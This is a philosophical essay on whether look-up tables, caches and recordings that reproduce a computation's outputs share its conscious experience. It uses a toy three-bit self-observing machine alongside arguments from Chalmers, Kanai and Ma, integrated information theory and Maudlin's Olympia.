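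Skipping ticks has a more serious effect. If the next two inputs are u and v, then two ticks from now x will have the value x XOR u, and y will have the value y XOR v. An engineer could therefore build the two-tick machine from two four-row tables, one for each register, with no connection between them. In the original, x and y affect each other at every tick. If you flip x, the difference moves to y at the next tick, back to x at the tick after that, and so on. In the two-tick machine, the difference stays in x. The two machines' registers match whenever they can be compared, but in the two-tick machine neither register influences the other. Anyone who thinks experience depends on how a system's parts interact has to count this as a loss.

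The bare table no longer has an x to flip. A commenter on *Time, panpsychism and substrate independence* makes a related point about a different series of replacements. Replacing a physical system with a computational simulation loses the physics, and replacing the simulation with something that merely behaves the same way loses its counterfactual possibilities. If nobody runs even that, the behavior never actually occurs. The commenter thinks any of these losses could affect consciousness.

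### Absorbing the observer

An engineer can turn the observed table into the extended table in two moves. The first replaces the observer's comparing circuit with a four-row table that gives the report for each combination of previous and present output. This leaves the observer's connections as they were, so Chalmers's replacement argument would cover it. In the second move, the engineer adds a column of reports to the 31 rows and discards both the four-row table and the one-bit store that held the previous output.

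The second move cuts the connection between the reports and what they are about. Suppose someone damages the row for the inputs 1, 0, so that its output is 0 instead of 1. In the example run, the outputs become 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The running observer responds to the change and reports 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is correct because no output repeats. The extended table still reports 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Its reports agreed with its outputs before the damage only because whoever filled in the table had made them agree.

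Moravec had a different argument that a table preserves what matters. As Hal explained in an earlier message, Moravec held that a conscious program and its table are isomorphic, meaning that each can be derived from the other. You make the table by running the program through every possible conversation. The table then supposedly contains enough information to work out every detail of the program. Hal's worry about private thoughts was an objection to this last claim.

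The toy machine supports Hal. The bare table shows that the original had at least four states, because each combination of x and y leads to a different pair of outputs, but it doesn't show whether there was also an observer. The extended table contains the observer's reports but doesn't show what the observer read, because an observer that compares x with y produces the same 31 rows as one that compares successive outputs. The self-observing process and the observed table therefore have the same extended table. If their experiences differ, the extended table cannot have the same experience as both. So anyone who defends step 3 by saying that a table always keeps the experience of its original must also accept step 2.

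### States that are only addresses

Corbin thought that experience was already absent by the stage of the next-state table. In a 2008 message, *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, Corbin returned to the Game of Life table in which each state is just the address of the next one. For a board a trillion cells wide and a trillion high, that address would be 10^24 bits long.

Corbin worried this was still too close to calculation, because someone could unpack the address, apply the rule to it and work out the next state. He therefore added a hash function, which scrambles each state into an address that no other state shares. If you spoke to such a device, it would add your syllable to its present state, scramble the result and fetch its next state, which might include the start of a reply. Corbin thought this was surely not conscious activity.

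Finney disagreed, arguing that the index into such a table carries as much information as your brain and that each change in the index is just as causal as the changes in your brain (quoted in Corbin 2001, *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*). Moravec had described something similar in 1999. He pictured the table as a tree in which one node is active at a time and each input determines which branch the activity follows next. For a hundred years of typed conversation with a tick every millisecond, the tree would need roughly 10^(10^13) nodes. Moravec thought the tree would be a conscious being if its contents encoded coherent conversations that showed memory, learning and feelings.

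Corbin accepted that the changes of address were causal, but replied that scrambling a state and fetching another doesn't mirror the structure of a tightly connected computation. He called the causation in the original computation "microcausality". For example, a glider, a small pattern that moves across the board, appears in its new position because of where it was a tick earlier, whatever is happening elsewhere. Fetching the whole board from a table involves only what he called "macrocausality".

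Scrambling the addresses changes less than Corbin needs it to. If someone shuffles the eight rows of the toy machine's next-state table and adds a circuit that finds the right one, x and y are still in their registers, and flipping either still has the right effect on the next state. Only the simple route from one register to the other is lost. Corbin therefore has to claim that experience depends on such local routes. But in his reply to Finney he says it wouldn't matter if part of the board stopped halfway through a calculation and a group of people completed some of the steps by hand. If that wouldn't matter, it is hard to see why it would matter if they looked up the answer for one small patch, which is how Hal's series begins.

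Corbin abandoned strict functionalism more because of its consequences. He thought it led to the "theory of dust", on which all experiences are really happening in clouds of dust if one looks at the dust in the right way. Nothing anyone did would then matter, and one would have to dismiss ordinary moral concern for other people's suffering. Denying that look-up tables are conscious seemed to him the only way out. He admitted hoping, for the sake of his own world-view, that someone could refute Finney's point.

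Unwelcome consequences can be a good reason to reject a theory, but they don't show which part of it is wrong. A complete table also differs from a cloud of dust or a recording. Finney agreed with Corbin that a recording doesn't implement the original program, because it can't handle other inputs, but pointed out that this objection doesn't apply to the complete table. Corbin's first message had left the complete table as a separate question.

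Moravec accepts much of what Corbin wanted to avoid. In his 1998 essay, he says that one can regard any interactive mechanism, even a person, as a compact encoding of a script with responses for all possible input histories. He thinks that minds consist of abstract relationships, and that brains, computers and books are only ways of looking at them. With the right interpretation, one could find a mind in the jostling atoms of a rock. He even says that the suffering in a simulation exists whether or not anyone runs it. On this view, caching can't destroy an experience because running the program didn't create it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the gradual series or the observer.

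### Whether there has to be a cut-off

Someone who rejects Moravec's view but accepts that small caches are harmless still has to answer Hal. Tomasik (2013) offers one answer. Most of what the brain does is unconscious, and Tomasik thinks we could replace the unconscious parts with almost anything that gave the same results. For example, decision trees could classify objects for us, or a computer in a neighbouring city could, if it responded quickly enough. You couldn't tell the difference, because the conscious parts of your mind would receive the same information as before.

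Tomasik sees that the boundaries of the unconscious parts are vague. If we keep removing whatever looks inessential, we may have nothing left, like someone who searches a box of stuffing for a ring, only to realise that the stuffing was the present. He doesn't conclude that we could replace the whole brain. If you insult a robot that runs on a giant look-up table and it cries, he thinks it hasn't suffered, because the important processing between the insult and the tears never took place. He suggests that how a process is carried out matters more the closer it is to the core of consciousness, and that caching far from the core hardly matters.

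On this view, experience disappears gradually, with no exact point at which it ends. Tomasik can say this more easily than many other people can, because he thinks that what counts as suffering is partly a matter of choice. But if there is always a definite fact about whether a system feels anything, the last trace of experience must disappear at some exact point.

*Gosper's hierarchy of needs* (2016), a follow-up to the blog post about copied minds, compares caching to learning a skill. Tying your shoes once took all your attention, but now you do it without thinking about the details. The post suggests that losing awareness of details is part of being human, and raises the question of how far up the process could go. The comparison helps critics of the table at least as much as its defenders, because we no longer experience the steps we have made automatic. But the comparison is loose,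 since a practised person still makes the movements of tying a knot, whereas a cache can skip the steps altogether.

Small steps don't by themselves show that the two ends of a series are alike. Corbin warns against reasoning that because one atom is not intelligent and adding another can't make the difference, no collection of atoms is intelligent. One can also run Hal's series backwards. Suppose that a bare table feels nothing. Replacing one of its look-ups with a short calculation surely can't create an experience. Repeating that step until we reach the original process would then seem to show that the process feels nothing either.

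A defender can reply that Hal only asked for an explanation of the cut-off. Chalmers responds to a similar objection to his own series by accepting a continuum of cases. He says he has an independent reason to think the intermediate ones are impossible, which is that Joe would be so badly mistaken about his own experience.

This reason doesn't carry over to every cache. Chalmers keeps the organisation the same throughout, and notes that in familiar cases of fading, such as falling asleep, the way we function changes too. Caching changes how a system works inside but leaves its speech the same. Suppose a cache has replaced the processes a woman uses to judge what she is seeing. When she says "That's bright red", she may not be making a judgement, so there may be no mistaken belief to explain. But if the cache has replaced only her colour vision and her judgement still works normally, she is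 much more like Joe, so it is harder to believe that her experience has faded.

The order of the changes therefore matters. In the toy machine, an engineer could replace the observer with stored reports first and leave x and y running, or replace x and y first and leave the observer running. Both routes end at the extended table. Someone who accepts Rosenthal's theory would expect the experience to end when the observer is replaced, which happens early on the first route and late on the second. Someone who thinks that experience belongs to the interaction between x and y would expect it to end late on the first route and early on the second. Each has a reason for the cut-off, because each can name the part that has stopped working. In a brain, though, each of these parts would contain a huge number of neurons, which an engineer could replace a few at a time. Hal's question about whether experience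 fades or suddenly vanishes would then arise again within that part.

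## Which internal structure has to match

Anyone who answers Hal by naming the part that has stopped working needs to know which parts matter and how much they may change. The same question applies to the words "functionally equivalent" in the four-step argument. Kanai and Ma give two exact definitions of sameness of function, and a table and a running process are the same under only one of them.

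### Merging states that behave alike

In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma merge two states when they have the same complete future behaviour, where b_s(w) is again the output that follows the inputs w:

s ~ s′ if and only if b_s(w) = b_s′(w) for every finite w

If you leave out the states the system can never reach and merge the rest by this rule, you get what they call its canonical functional structure. Their example is a machine with four states, a, b, c and d. It outputs "even" in a and b, and "odd" in c and d. An input of 0 moves it between a and b, or between c and d, while an input of 1 moves it from one pair to the other. No sequence of inputs could reveal whether it started in a or b, so those two merge, and so do c and d. This leaves a two-state machine in which 0 changes nothing and 1 switches between even and odd.

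The three-bit machine has eight states. If x is the only output, m never affects the output, so the eight states merge into four and the description no longer includes the observer. If the reports also count as output, all eight states remain distinct.

Kanai and Ma prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure. After any input history u, a system has a definite pattern of responses to whatever inputs come next. These patterns can serve as the states of a machine, with inputs moving it from one pattern to another. In any system with the same behaviour, the state reached after u corresponds to the pattern that remains after u. Two states correspond to the same pattern exactly when the system would behave the same way from either one onward, and the rule merges exactly those states. The system therefore reduces to the constructed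 machine, whatever its original internal structure.

An extended table with no last row shrinks in the same way. For example, the inputs 0, 0 leave the three-bit machine in its starting state. The table therefore gives the same answers to any later inputs whether the record so far is empty or 0, 0, and those two records merge. Merging all such records leaves eight groups, one for each state of the original machine.

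### The case for stopping at the boundary

A functionalist who cares only about inputs and outputs can hold a subtler view than crude behaviourism, because the complete pattern covers what a system would do in every possible situation. It therefore includes the effects of memories, moods and plans that may not show for years. On this view, two people who both say "I'm fine" today are in different states if only one of them would burst into tears when asked again tomorrow. The view also has a simple rule that an internal detail matters if it could ever affect what the system does. Anyone who wants a stricter standard has to explain why experience should depend on a difference that could never show in words or movement.

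In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) direct this challenge at what they call causal structure theories, which hold that experience depends on how a system's elements interact. According to one example, recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. In a feedforward network, signals never loop back. But mathematicians have shown that a feedforward network can match the input-output function of any network with loops to any degree of accuracy, though it often needs many more neurons.

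Suppose a surgeon replaces the looping networks that process sound in a patient's brain with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she still talks about enjoying the sound of the rain. Any experiment that relies on what she reports will give the same result as before the surgery. Researchers can't treat loops as a sign of experience from the start, because they are trying to find out which brain activity goes with experience. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are false if the patient still hears, and outside science if she doesn't. They think a scientific theory has to describe consciousness by what it does.

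They don't mean this as a defence of tables. They favour theories such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is made available to many parts of the brain at once, and they show that a feedforward network could also broadcast information this way. But a table of a person's outputs would give the same reports without broadcasting anything. If identical reports count against a theory that requires loops, they seem to count equally against one that requires broadcasting. Experience could then depend only on inputs and outputs. An input-output functionalist would welcome that result, but most people who find the implant convincing would not, because they are imagining a patient whose brain is otherwise intact.

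### Reaching inside the machine

Kanai and Ma came to think that their first definition was incomplete, because it ignores the mechanisms that produce the outputs. Their enriched definition adds interventions, which force an internal part to take a certain value, and readouts, which measure one or more parts. Let ρ_s(a, w, J) be the series of values that readout J would show if someone made intervention a on a system in state s and then supplied the inputs w. Two states are now the same only if

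ρ_s(a, w, J) = ρ_s′(a, w, J) for every a, w and J

To show that two systems have the same organisation, one has to pair off their states, inputs, interventions and readouts so that corresponding actions always have corresponding results. If the only readout is the system's output and the only interventions are ordinary inputs, this test is the same as the old definition. The states must also be real divisions in each system, with their own effects, and not a code that an observer has fitted to it.

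If experience depends only on this organisation, two systems with the same organisation have the same experience. Kanai and Ma call this an almost immediate consequence of their definitions, but defending the premise is difficult.

They test the definition on four devices meant to reproduce their two-bit machine. A recurrent device with one register for x and another for y passes, because forcing either register to a new value has the same later effects as in the original machine.

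An unfolded circuit gives the right outputs but fails, because no single part of it does the job of the recurrent device's register y throughout a run. The circuit has a separate node for each bit at each time, from x0 and y0 to x4 and y4 for a run of four inputs, and each node receives its value once. (For a hundred inputs, it needs 202 nodes, while a bare table needs about 2.5 × 10^30 rows.) In the recurrent device, clamping one register holds y at 0 from time 1 onwards, and the outputs of the example run become 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. In the circuit, fixing y1 alone at 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and matching the device's outputs requires fixing y2 and y3 as well. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this difference matters for experience.

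A boundary table, which stores only the outputs, also fails because it has no part whose value someone could change to alter x, and no part from which they could read y. A trace player fails even the first definition.

These verdicts partly answer Doerig and colleagues. Unfolding a network preserves its outputs but not its organisation, so someone who thinks organisation matters can consistently deny that the two networks are equivalent. But this doesn't explain how anyone could discover that the patient with the implant had stopped hearing.

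### Setting y to 0

At time 1 in the example run, x and y are both 1. Suppose someone sets y to 0 at that moment. In the self-observing process, x becomes 0 at the next tick, and the observer registers that x and y differed. The output and the report at time 2 are therefore both 0 instead of 1.

The next-state table gives the same result. With x = 1, y = 0 and an input of 0, the device reads a different row and copies 0 into the registers for x and m. The other three machines have no part that holds y, so the closest possible change is to tamper with their record of inputs.

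| Machine | Part that holds y | Change at time 1 | Output at time 2 | Report at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-observing process | Register | Set y to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare table | None | Rewrite the recorded input as 0 | 0 | None |
| Observed table | None | Rewrite the recorded input as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extended table | None | Rewrite the recorded input as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-state table | Register | Set y to 0 | 0 | 0 |

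The last two columns seem to favour the extended table. In this machine, the latest input affects only y, so changing the latest entry in the record always has the same later effects as flipping y. A defender of the table might say this entry is y in another form.

But the entry doesn't have the value of y, since at time 2, y is 1 and the latest entry is 0. Holding the entry fixed also has the wrong effects. Holding y at 0 from time 1 onwards gives the outputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, whereas a device that records every input as 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. One successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that two parts correspond. The parts have to match across all the readouts and interventions that count.

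Kanai and Ma concede that a table could pass their test if its physical organisation supported the same responses, but they add that it would then no longer be a table in the objectionable sense. The next-state table is an example. It stores all its answers, but the registers determine which row it reads next, so changing a register affects everything that follows. Adding columns for x and y to the extended table and displaying them on lights wouldn't have the same effect, because switching off the light for y wouldn't change which row the device reads next.

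A builder could improve the extended table by adding two buttons, labelled "set y to 0" and "set y to 1", and including any presses in the record. Each tick would then have six possibilities, since there are two possible inputs and the user can press either button or neither. A table for up to four ticks would need 1,555 rows. Pressing "set y to 0" at time 1 would produce an output and a report of 0 at time 2, and the lights could show the correct values of x and y throughout. Adding more buttons would cover the other interventions. Everything now seems to correspond, but the device still has no part that holds y.

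Kanai and Ma require the parts that support such responses to help produce the system's present state, so they could object that the additional rows do nothing unless someone presses a button. But four of the eight rows in the next-state table also do nothing during the example run. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used another imaginary machine to ask whether idle parts can matter. A simpler way to exclude the table with buttons is to require x, y and m to be separate parts.

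### Chalmers's separate components

Chalmers builds his requirement of separate components into what he calls combinatorial-state automata. Each state is a list of components, such as [x, y, m], and each component has a rule that determines its next value from the whole current list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if its own state divides into corresponding components and every rule holds reliably. Chalmers suggests that each component should normally occupy a distinct physical region, though he allows that there may be alternatives.

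The rules have to hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur in a given run, so they already cover the change to y. A device in state [1, 0, 0] that receives an input of 0 must go to [0, 1, 0], however it reached the first state. The next-state table meets this condition. The extended table still fails, and adding buttons doesn't help. The unfolded circuit fails too if each component must stay in one region, because y keeps moving to a new node.

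Chalmers uses these conditions to answer the objection that you could find any computation in any object by labelling its states cleverly enough. The three-bit machine has sixteen combinations of state and input, and each must lead to the right one of eight states. The chance of getting all sixteen right at random is about one in 281 trillion. Chalmers's own example has a thousand components with ten possible values each. That gives at least 10^1000 conditions, each requiring one particular result out of at least 10^1000, so there is no reason to expect an object such as a wall to satisfy them.

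Brown argues that the protection is incomplete, because finite automata of this kind without inputs still have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers wanted to exclude. Miłkowski (2011) objects instead that specifying every computation in this form makes the account too narrow to be useful in the behavioural sciences. Neither objection helps the case for the extended table, which receives inputs and lacks the components.

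### Where the argument changes its meaning

The four-step argument looks convincing because each premise is plausible on some reading. People accept step 1 when they imagine chips replacing neurons, which keeps the system's parts and how they affect one another. They accept steps 2 and 3 when they see that the tables produce the same outputs and reports as the original. So "functionally equivalent" means internal equivalence in step 1 but boundary equivalence in steps 2 and 3. This is equivocation, so step 4 doesn't follow.

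If we use internal equivalence throughout, step 3 is false because the extended table has no part that corresponds to the observer. Step 2 is also false if the observer reads stored answers. Live registers for x and y would make step 2 true, but they would also make the observed table a next-state table, which is even less like an extended table.

Using boundary equivalence throughout removes the equivocation, but step 1 then becomes a claim about inputs and outputs alone. Neither Chalmers's replacement argument nor multiple realisability supports that claim.

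Because of this equivocation, the argument doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. The extended table might have the same experience as the original, but its matching reports would not be enough to show that it does.

### Why a perfect simulation might still lack experience

Supporters of integrated information theory reject even some versions of step 1 that require internal parts to match. They hold that a conscious system must have causal power over itself as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. A quantity called φ measures this power, and it is zero for any feedforward system. The theory also identifies each experience with a particular structure of causes and effects within the system. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) describe consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing". A camera can be programmed to fix on a dot on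 a blank screen, as your eyes can. But you also experience the expanse around the dot, with countless places that lie near one another or overlap. Albantakis and Tononi argue that nothing in the camera system need correspond to this experience of space.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates the difference with three systems that count coins. They have the same input-output function and equivalent overall dynamics, but their parts affect one another differently, so the theory assigns them different cause-effect structures. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, where one system is a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulates the other. The paper concludes that the two can be functionally equivalent and still differ in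 experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. On this theory, even a computer that simulated every neuron in your brain might not have your experience.

Tononi and Koch compare such a simulation to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. In *Consciousness* (2014), they say that one should look for experience in the computer's physical parts, such as its transistors. They suspect that these would form many tiny wholes, each with very little φ, rather than a single large one. They object to how present computers are wired, not to silicon itself. Albantakis and Tononi accept that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious.

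In the three-bit machine, the observer m reads x and y, but nothing reads m, so m can't belong to a whole that acts on itself. According to the theory, m would therefore add nothing to whatever experience the loop between x and y might have. This is almost the reverse of Rosenthal's theory, on which the higher-order state determines what the experience is like. An observer that also influenced the rest of the system, like the self-model in McDermott's robot, could be part of the whole.

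The case for the next-state table is weaker under integrated information theory than under the views of Chalmers or of Kanai and Ma. The table's registers respond correctly, but a supporter of the theory would also examine the memory cells and the circuits that find each row, and might conclude that the device breaks up into many small wholes.

Doerig and colleagues object that one can insert a device with very high φ into a feedforward network, then add a second network that cancels the device's effect on the signals. The outputs stay the same, but the φ of the whole can be as high as one likes. With the right device, a system could report that it sees a cat while, according to the theory, it experiences the smell of ham. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that the theory would then give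 us no reason to trust reports about experience, and they think the theory's own axioms rest on those reports.

The smell of ham example gives good reason to doubt integrated information theory's account of which experiences go with which structures. It is less useful as a defence of look-up tables. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on something besides inputs and outputs must accept that some possible system gives the usual reports without the usual experience, so integrated information theory is not alone in accepting such cases in principle.

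### Who decides what counts

Suppose one engineer builds the circuit for x XOR u from four NAND gates (a NAND gate gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1), and another builds it from relays. If the test includes interventions on the wires between the gates, these two versions of the self-observing process don't match. If it includes only interventions on the three registers, the two versions match, and the next-state table matches them as well. If it includes only inputs, outputs and reports, the extended table matches too. One can therefore get almost any verdict on the tables by changing the level of detail.

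A test that includes every detail would be useless, because no chip responds to every possible interference exactly as a neuron does. Kanai and Ma therefore also allow approximate matches. If the organisations of two systems differ by less than some small amount ε, and small changes in organisation never cause disproportionately large changes in experience, then the experiences differ by less than Lε, where L is a fixed number. This lets a functionalist talk about real brains. But it weakens "the same experience" to "a very similar experience", and the functionalist must still decide which differences count towards ε.

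In their first paper, Kanai and Ma say that a theorist has to choose the relevant inputs, outputs, interventions and timescale, and that this choice brings in the theory's substantive commitments. In the later paper, they want the system's own organisation to determine the choice. But they admit that their conditions may allow several levels of detail in the same system, and that they have no rule for picking one. They correctly point out that this doesn't affect their main result, which covers only what follows once the level is fixed. But someone who wants to know whether an actual table has experience still needs to know which level to use.

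Integrated information theory holds that experience occurs only at the scale where φ is greatest. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which describes the theory as strongly anti-functionalist, notes that it specifies how to divide up the world before measuring φ. Kanai and Ma question this division, because treating transistors as the units of a computer is already an outsider's choice, and a unit might instead be some combination of hardware elements. They also see no need to assume that a system can have experience at only one scale. If it can have experience at several, a simulation might be conscious at its own coarser scale, whatever is true of the transistors.

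Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take a more sceptical view in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that physical facts alone don't determine how to divide a system into states, where its boundary lies or how to match it to a computation. Requiring the description to follow a real mechanism reduces the number of systems that count as the same, but someone still has to identify those systems. They conclude that experience depends on metabolism and self-maintenance rather than computation.

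Their premise needs a qualification. Although we choose whether to ask if changing y affects the next output, the answer doesn't depend on our choice. Chalmers similarly says that every system implements many computations at once, and that whether a given one is among them is an objective matter. But this doesn't settle which of those computations the experience depends on. A person's pain doesn't depend on which interventions a philosopher lists. Turning to metabolism doesn't avoid the problem, because biologists also have to decide how much chemical detail matters before they can say that two creatures have the same metabolism.

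Tomasik suggests on his website, Reducing Suffering, that we could weight different interpretations of a system by how simple and reliable they are and how well they hold up in other circumstances. An extended table might then count to a small degree as a version of the original process. Like his answer to Hal's question about caches, this approach won't satisfy someone who thinks there is always a definite fact about whether a system feels anything.

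Kanai and Ma hope that researchers can use theories of consciousness to find the right interventions. A researcher who accepts global workspace theory, for example, could disrupt a candidate workspace and measure the effects on memory and report. But the choice of intervention depends on the theory. A follower of Rosenthal would intervene on the observer's higher-order states, and might find that an observed table matched the original if those states had survived the replacement. Someone who thinks that experience consists in feedback would intervene on x and y, and would find that the same table contained neither x nor y.

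## Table rows that are never read

Whether two machines are equivalent depends partly on what each would do with inputs that may never arrive. But an experience happens during an actual run, and most of a machine's possible responses play no part in that run.

The example run, with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, reads 5 of the extended table's 31 rows. Suppose someone deletes the other 26 before the run starts. The outputs are still 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and the reports are still 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Deleting rows would shorten the searches of a device that checks every key in turn, so suppose instead that each input sets a switch, like the points on a railway, and a signal follows the open track to the right row. The signal never enters the branches that lead to the missing rows, so every event in the run is the same as before. But the table has become a recording, and it would have nothing to output if the first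 input were 0.

An input-output functionalist who thinks that the full table is conscious and the recording isn't has to say that the unread rows affect experience, because they are the only difference between the two. A critic who denies that the table has experience because no part of it holds y can say that deleting those rows makes no difference. But machines with the right parts also have unused responses, like the four rows that the next-state table never reads in this run. In the self-observing process, the circuit for x XOR u never receives two 0s. A NAND gate would output 1 for that input instead of 0, but it would have produced the same values of y throughout the run.

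The timing of the deletion also matters. Once the first input has turned out to be 1, the device can never reach the 15 rows whose keys begin with 0, so a technician could delete them then without changing anything the device might still do. The second input puts 7 more rows out of reach, the third 3 and the fourth 1, for a total of 26. If the technician deletes each group as it goes out of reach, the same five rows are left at the end, but at every moment the device could have responded correctly to whatever came next. A defender of unread rows can accommodate this case by claiming only that experience depends on the rows the device could still reach. Deleting all 26 in advance is harder for the defender to accommodate.

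### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used a machine of this kind to attack the theory that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. He worked with Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a machine table, and argued that three claims can't all be true:

1. There is some program and some starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
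2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, over that period.

Some evidence supports the third claim, since stimulating part of a brain can cause a pain or a visual experience at that moment. The claim implies that placing an inert object near a system, without any causal contact, can't start or stop an experience.

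Maudlin then asks how little a machine could do and still run the program. He begins with Klara, a machine that runs it in the ordinary way. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each storing a bit by being full or empty. Maudlin knows the order in which Klara will visit the troughs on the chosen run, so he can set them out in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts another one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

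Olympia starts as an arm that travels along the row once. It fills some troughs from a hose and empties others by hitting a rod attached to the drain plug. The arm makes every change to the tape that Klara would make, in the same order. But it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't processing any information and, by the second claim, has no toothache.

To supply the missing responses, Maudlin fits each trough with a float and latches it at the level the water will have on the chosen run. Beside each trough he puts a copy of Klara, with a block of wood holding its gears in the state Klara would have reached by that point in the run. A chain connects the block to the float. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move when the arm released the latch. The chain would then pull out the block, the copy of Klara would take over, and the arm would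 stop. With these additions, Olympia responds correctly to every possible tape, so it is running the program and, by the first claim, has a toothache.

On the chosen run, however, no float moves and no gear turns. The arm does what it did before Maudlin added the copies, so by the third claim the copies can't have produced a toothache. The five rows of the extended table that are read are like Olympia's arm, and the other 26 are like the motionless copies of Klara.

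Maudlin argues that two machines can have the same physical activity even if they would respond differently to other inputs. His example is a pinball table. If you remove some pins that the ball never touches, it follows the same path for the same physical reasons, although a different launch might now have a different result. He also describes two small changes to Olympia. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara. It touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the wooden block came out. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. Either change stops Olympia from running the program, so a defender of the first two claims has to say that it ends the toothache, even though it changes nothing that happens during the run.

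Maudlin says that, for all he knows, suitably constructed troughs and hoses could have toothaches, so his argument doesn't rely on the oddness of the materials. He also doesn't assume that any complex object runs every program. As Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Maudlin grants that requiring the right counterfactuals prevents this. But this requirement creates a problem, because it also makes idle machinery matter.

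### Does Olympia compute?

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that it doesn't, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs has no effect on how the arm moves. This is a good reason to exclude the arm, but each input to the table sets a switch that helps direct the signal to a row, and it would still do so if the other 26 rows were missing. Barnes's condition therefore distinguishes the full table from a device that ignores its inputs and plays a tape, but not from the five-row version.

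Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to make the idle machinery unnecessary. On Klein's account, whether a computation takes place depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. The rusting chains no longer matter, because they aren't part of that material. But if a machine needs to handle only the inputs it receives, the run may not determine which program it is running. During the example run, a NAND gate does everything that the circuit for x XOR u does. If programs containing these two operations corresponded to different experiences, Klein would need a further fact to determine which program was running.

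Klein later took a different approach in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*. He accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it has the architecture of a Turing machine. He classes machines that merely reproduce a planned series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which can get some answers from an "oracle" in a single step. He does so even if the machines would have acted like Turing machines in other circumstances. Someone who thinks that experience requires a particular architecture could therefore deny that Olympia has experience, and probably that the extended table does too, since it gets every answer in one step.

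Chalmers has to reject Maudlin's third claim, because his own conditions for the right organisation include transitions that never occur. He could perhaps deny that Olympia has the right organisation, because no single part holds the machine's state throughout. While the arm is moving, its position represents the state, but if a copy of Klara took over, the state would be in that copy's gears. But that reply wouldn't help with the self-observing process, where swapping one gate changes the organisation without changing any register during the run.

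Christopher Maloney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, defended a similar view on the mailing list where Hal discussed caches. He argued that computation depends on the whole physical structure, including inactive parts, because those parts change the counterfactuals and so change the program. Bruno Marchal, also on the list, asked how an inactive block could be needed for an experience during a single run. Maloney's point is plausible as an account of what it is to run a program. A calculator that would get 7 × 8 wrong has a faulty program even if nobody ever enters 7 × 8. But this doesn't explain why an experience such as a toothache should depend on the strength of a slack chain.

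Kanai and Ma give the most recent reply. Their test counts only parts that help to produce the system's present state. The copies of Klara fail because they do nothing on the actual run. (Kanai and Ma describe the arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm is the part that moves.) The register for y passes because the self-observing process reads and rewrites it at every tick. The test gives a principled reason to ignore Olympia's blocks and chains, but it helps less when an active part has a response that the run never uses. The circuit for x XOR u works at every tick, but a fault that showed only when it received two 0s would affect the example run no more than Maudlin's piece of metal would.

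### Playing a recording onto the original

In *The Story of a Brain*, which Maudlin discusses in a note, Arnold Zuboff imagines cutting the connections between neurons and fitting each neuron with a device that makes it fire at the right moment. The neurons could then be scattered across the universe and still fire in the same pattern. Maudlin thinks that defenders of computation have a good answer to this case. They can say that the scattered neurons no longer run the program, because each neuron now fires regardless of what the others do.

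Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, makes that answer harder to accept by leaving the connections in place. He defines counterfactual sensitivity as a system's ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs. According to the blog Conscious Entities, he first imagines running a conscious program again without the branches it didn't use the first time, which is like deleting the 26 rows. The second run seems to be only a replay. He then imagines a physical Game of Life whose cells signal to their neighbours with light. The grid runs a computer that simulates his friend Woody's brain. He records a run, then repeats it while a projector shines the recording onto the grid.

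The projected light prevents the process from going any other way, so the system loses its counterfactual sensitivity. But every cell still detects light and follows the usual rule. Muhlestein dims the cells so that the total light is the same with and without the projector. It is hard to believe that the projector ends the simulated person's experience. He concludes that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory.

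Peter, who writes Conscious Entities, recalls that he once had a different answer. He thought it mattered whether the successive states caused one another in the right way, and that the projector was irrelevant unless it disrupted this. This answer fits the pinball table well, but Peter admits that he could never say exactly which causal relations were the right ones. The answer would probably count against the extended table, because reading one row doesn't cause the next row to contain what it does. This is equally true of the 31-row and five-row versions.

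### From a replay to a tape in a drawer

If a replay can have experience, perhaps the recording has it even when nobody plays it. Phil Goetz considers this possibility in *The conscious tape*, a blog post that he introduces as one question and no answers. He had noticed himself switching between two ideas about consciousness, neither of which he could accept. The first is that consciousness is what a computation produces, so the algorithm, machinery and timing don't matter as long as the output is right. Someone could write the whole output on a tape without losing any information, so the tape itself should be conscious. The second is that consciousness is the process of computing. But Goetz thought that in a purely computational analysis, one way of reaching an output could never have an extra effect that another way lacks.

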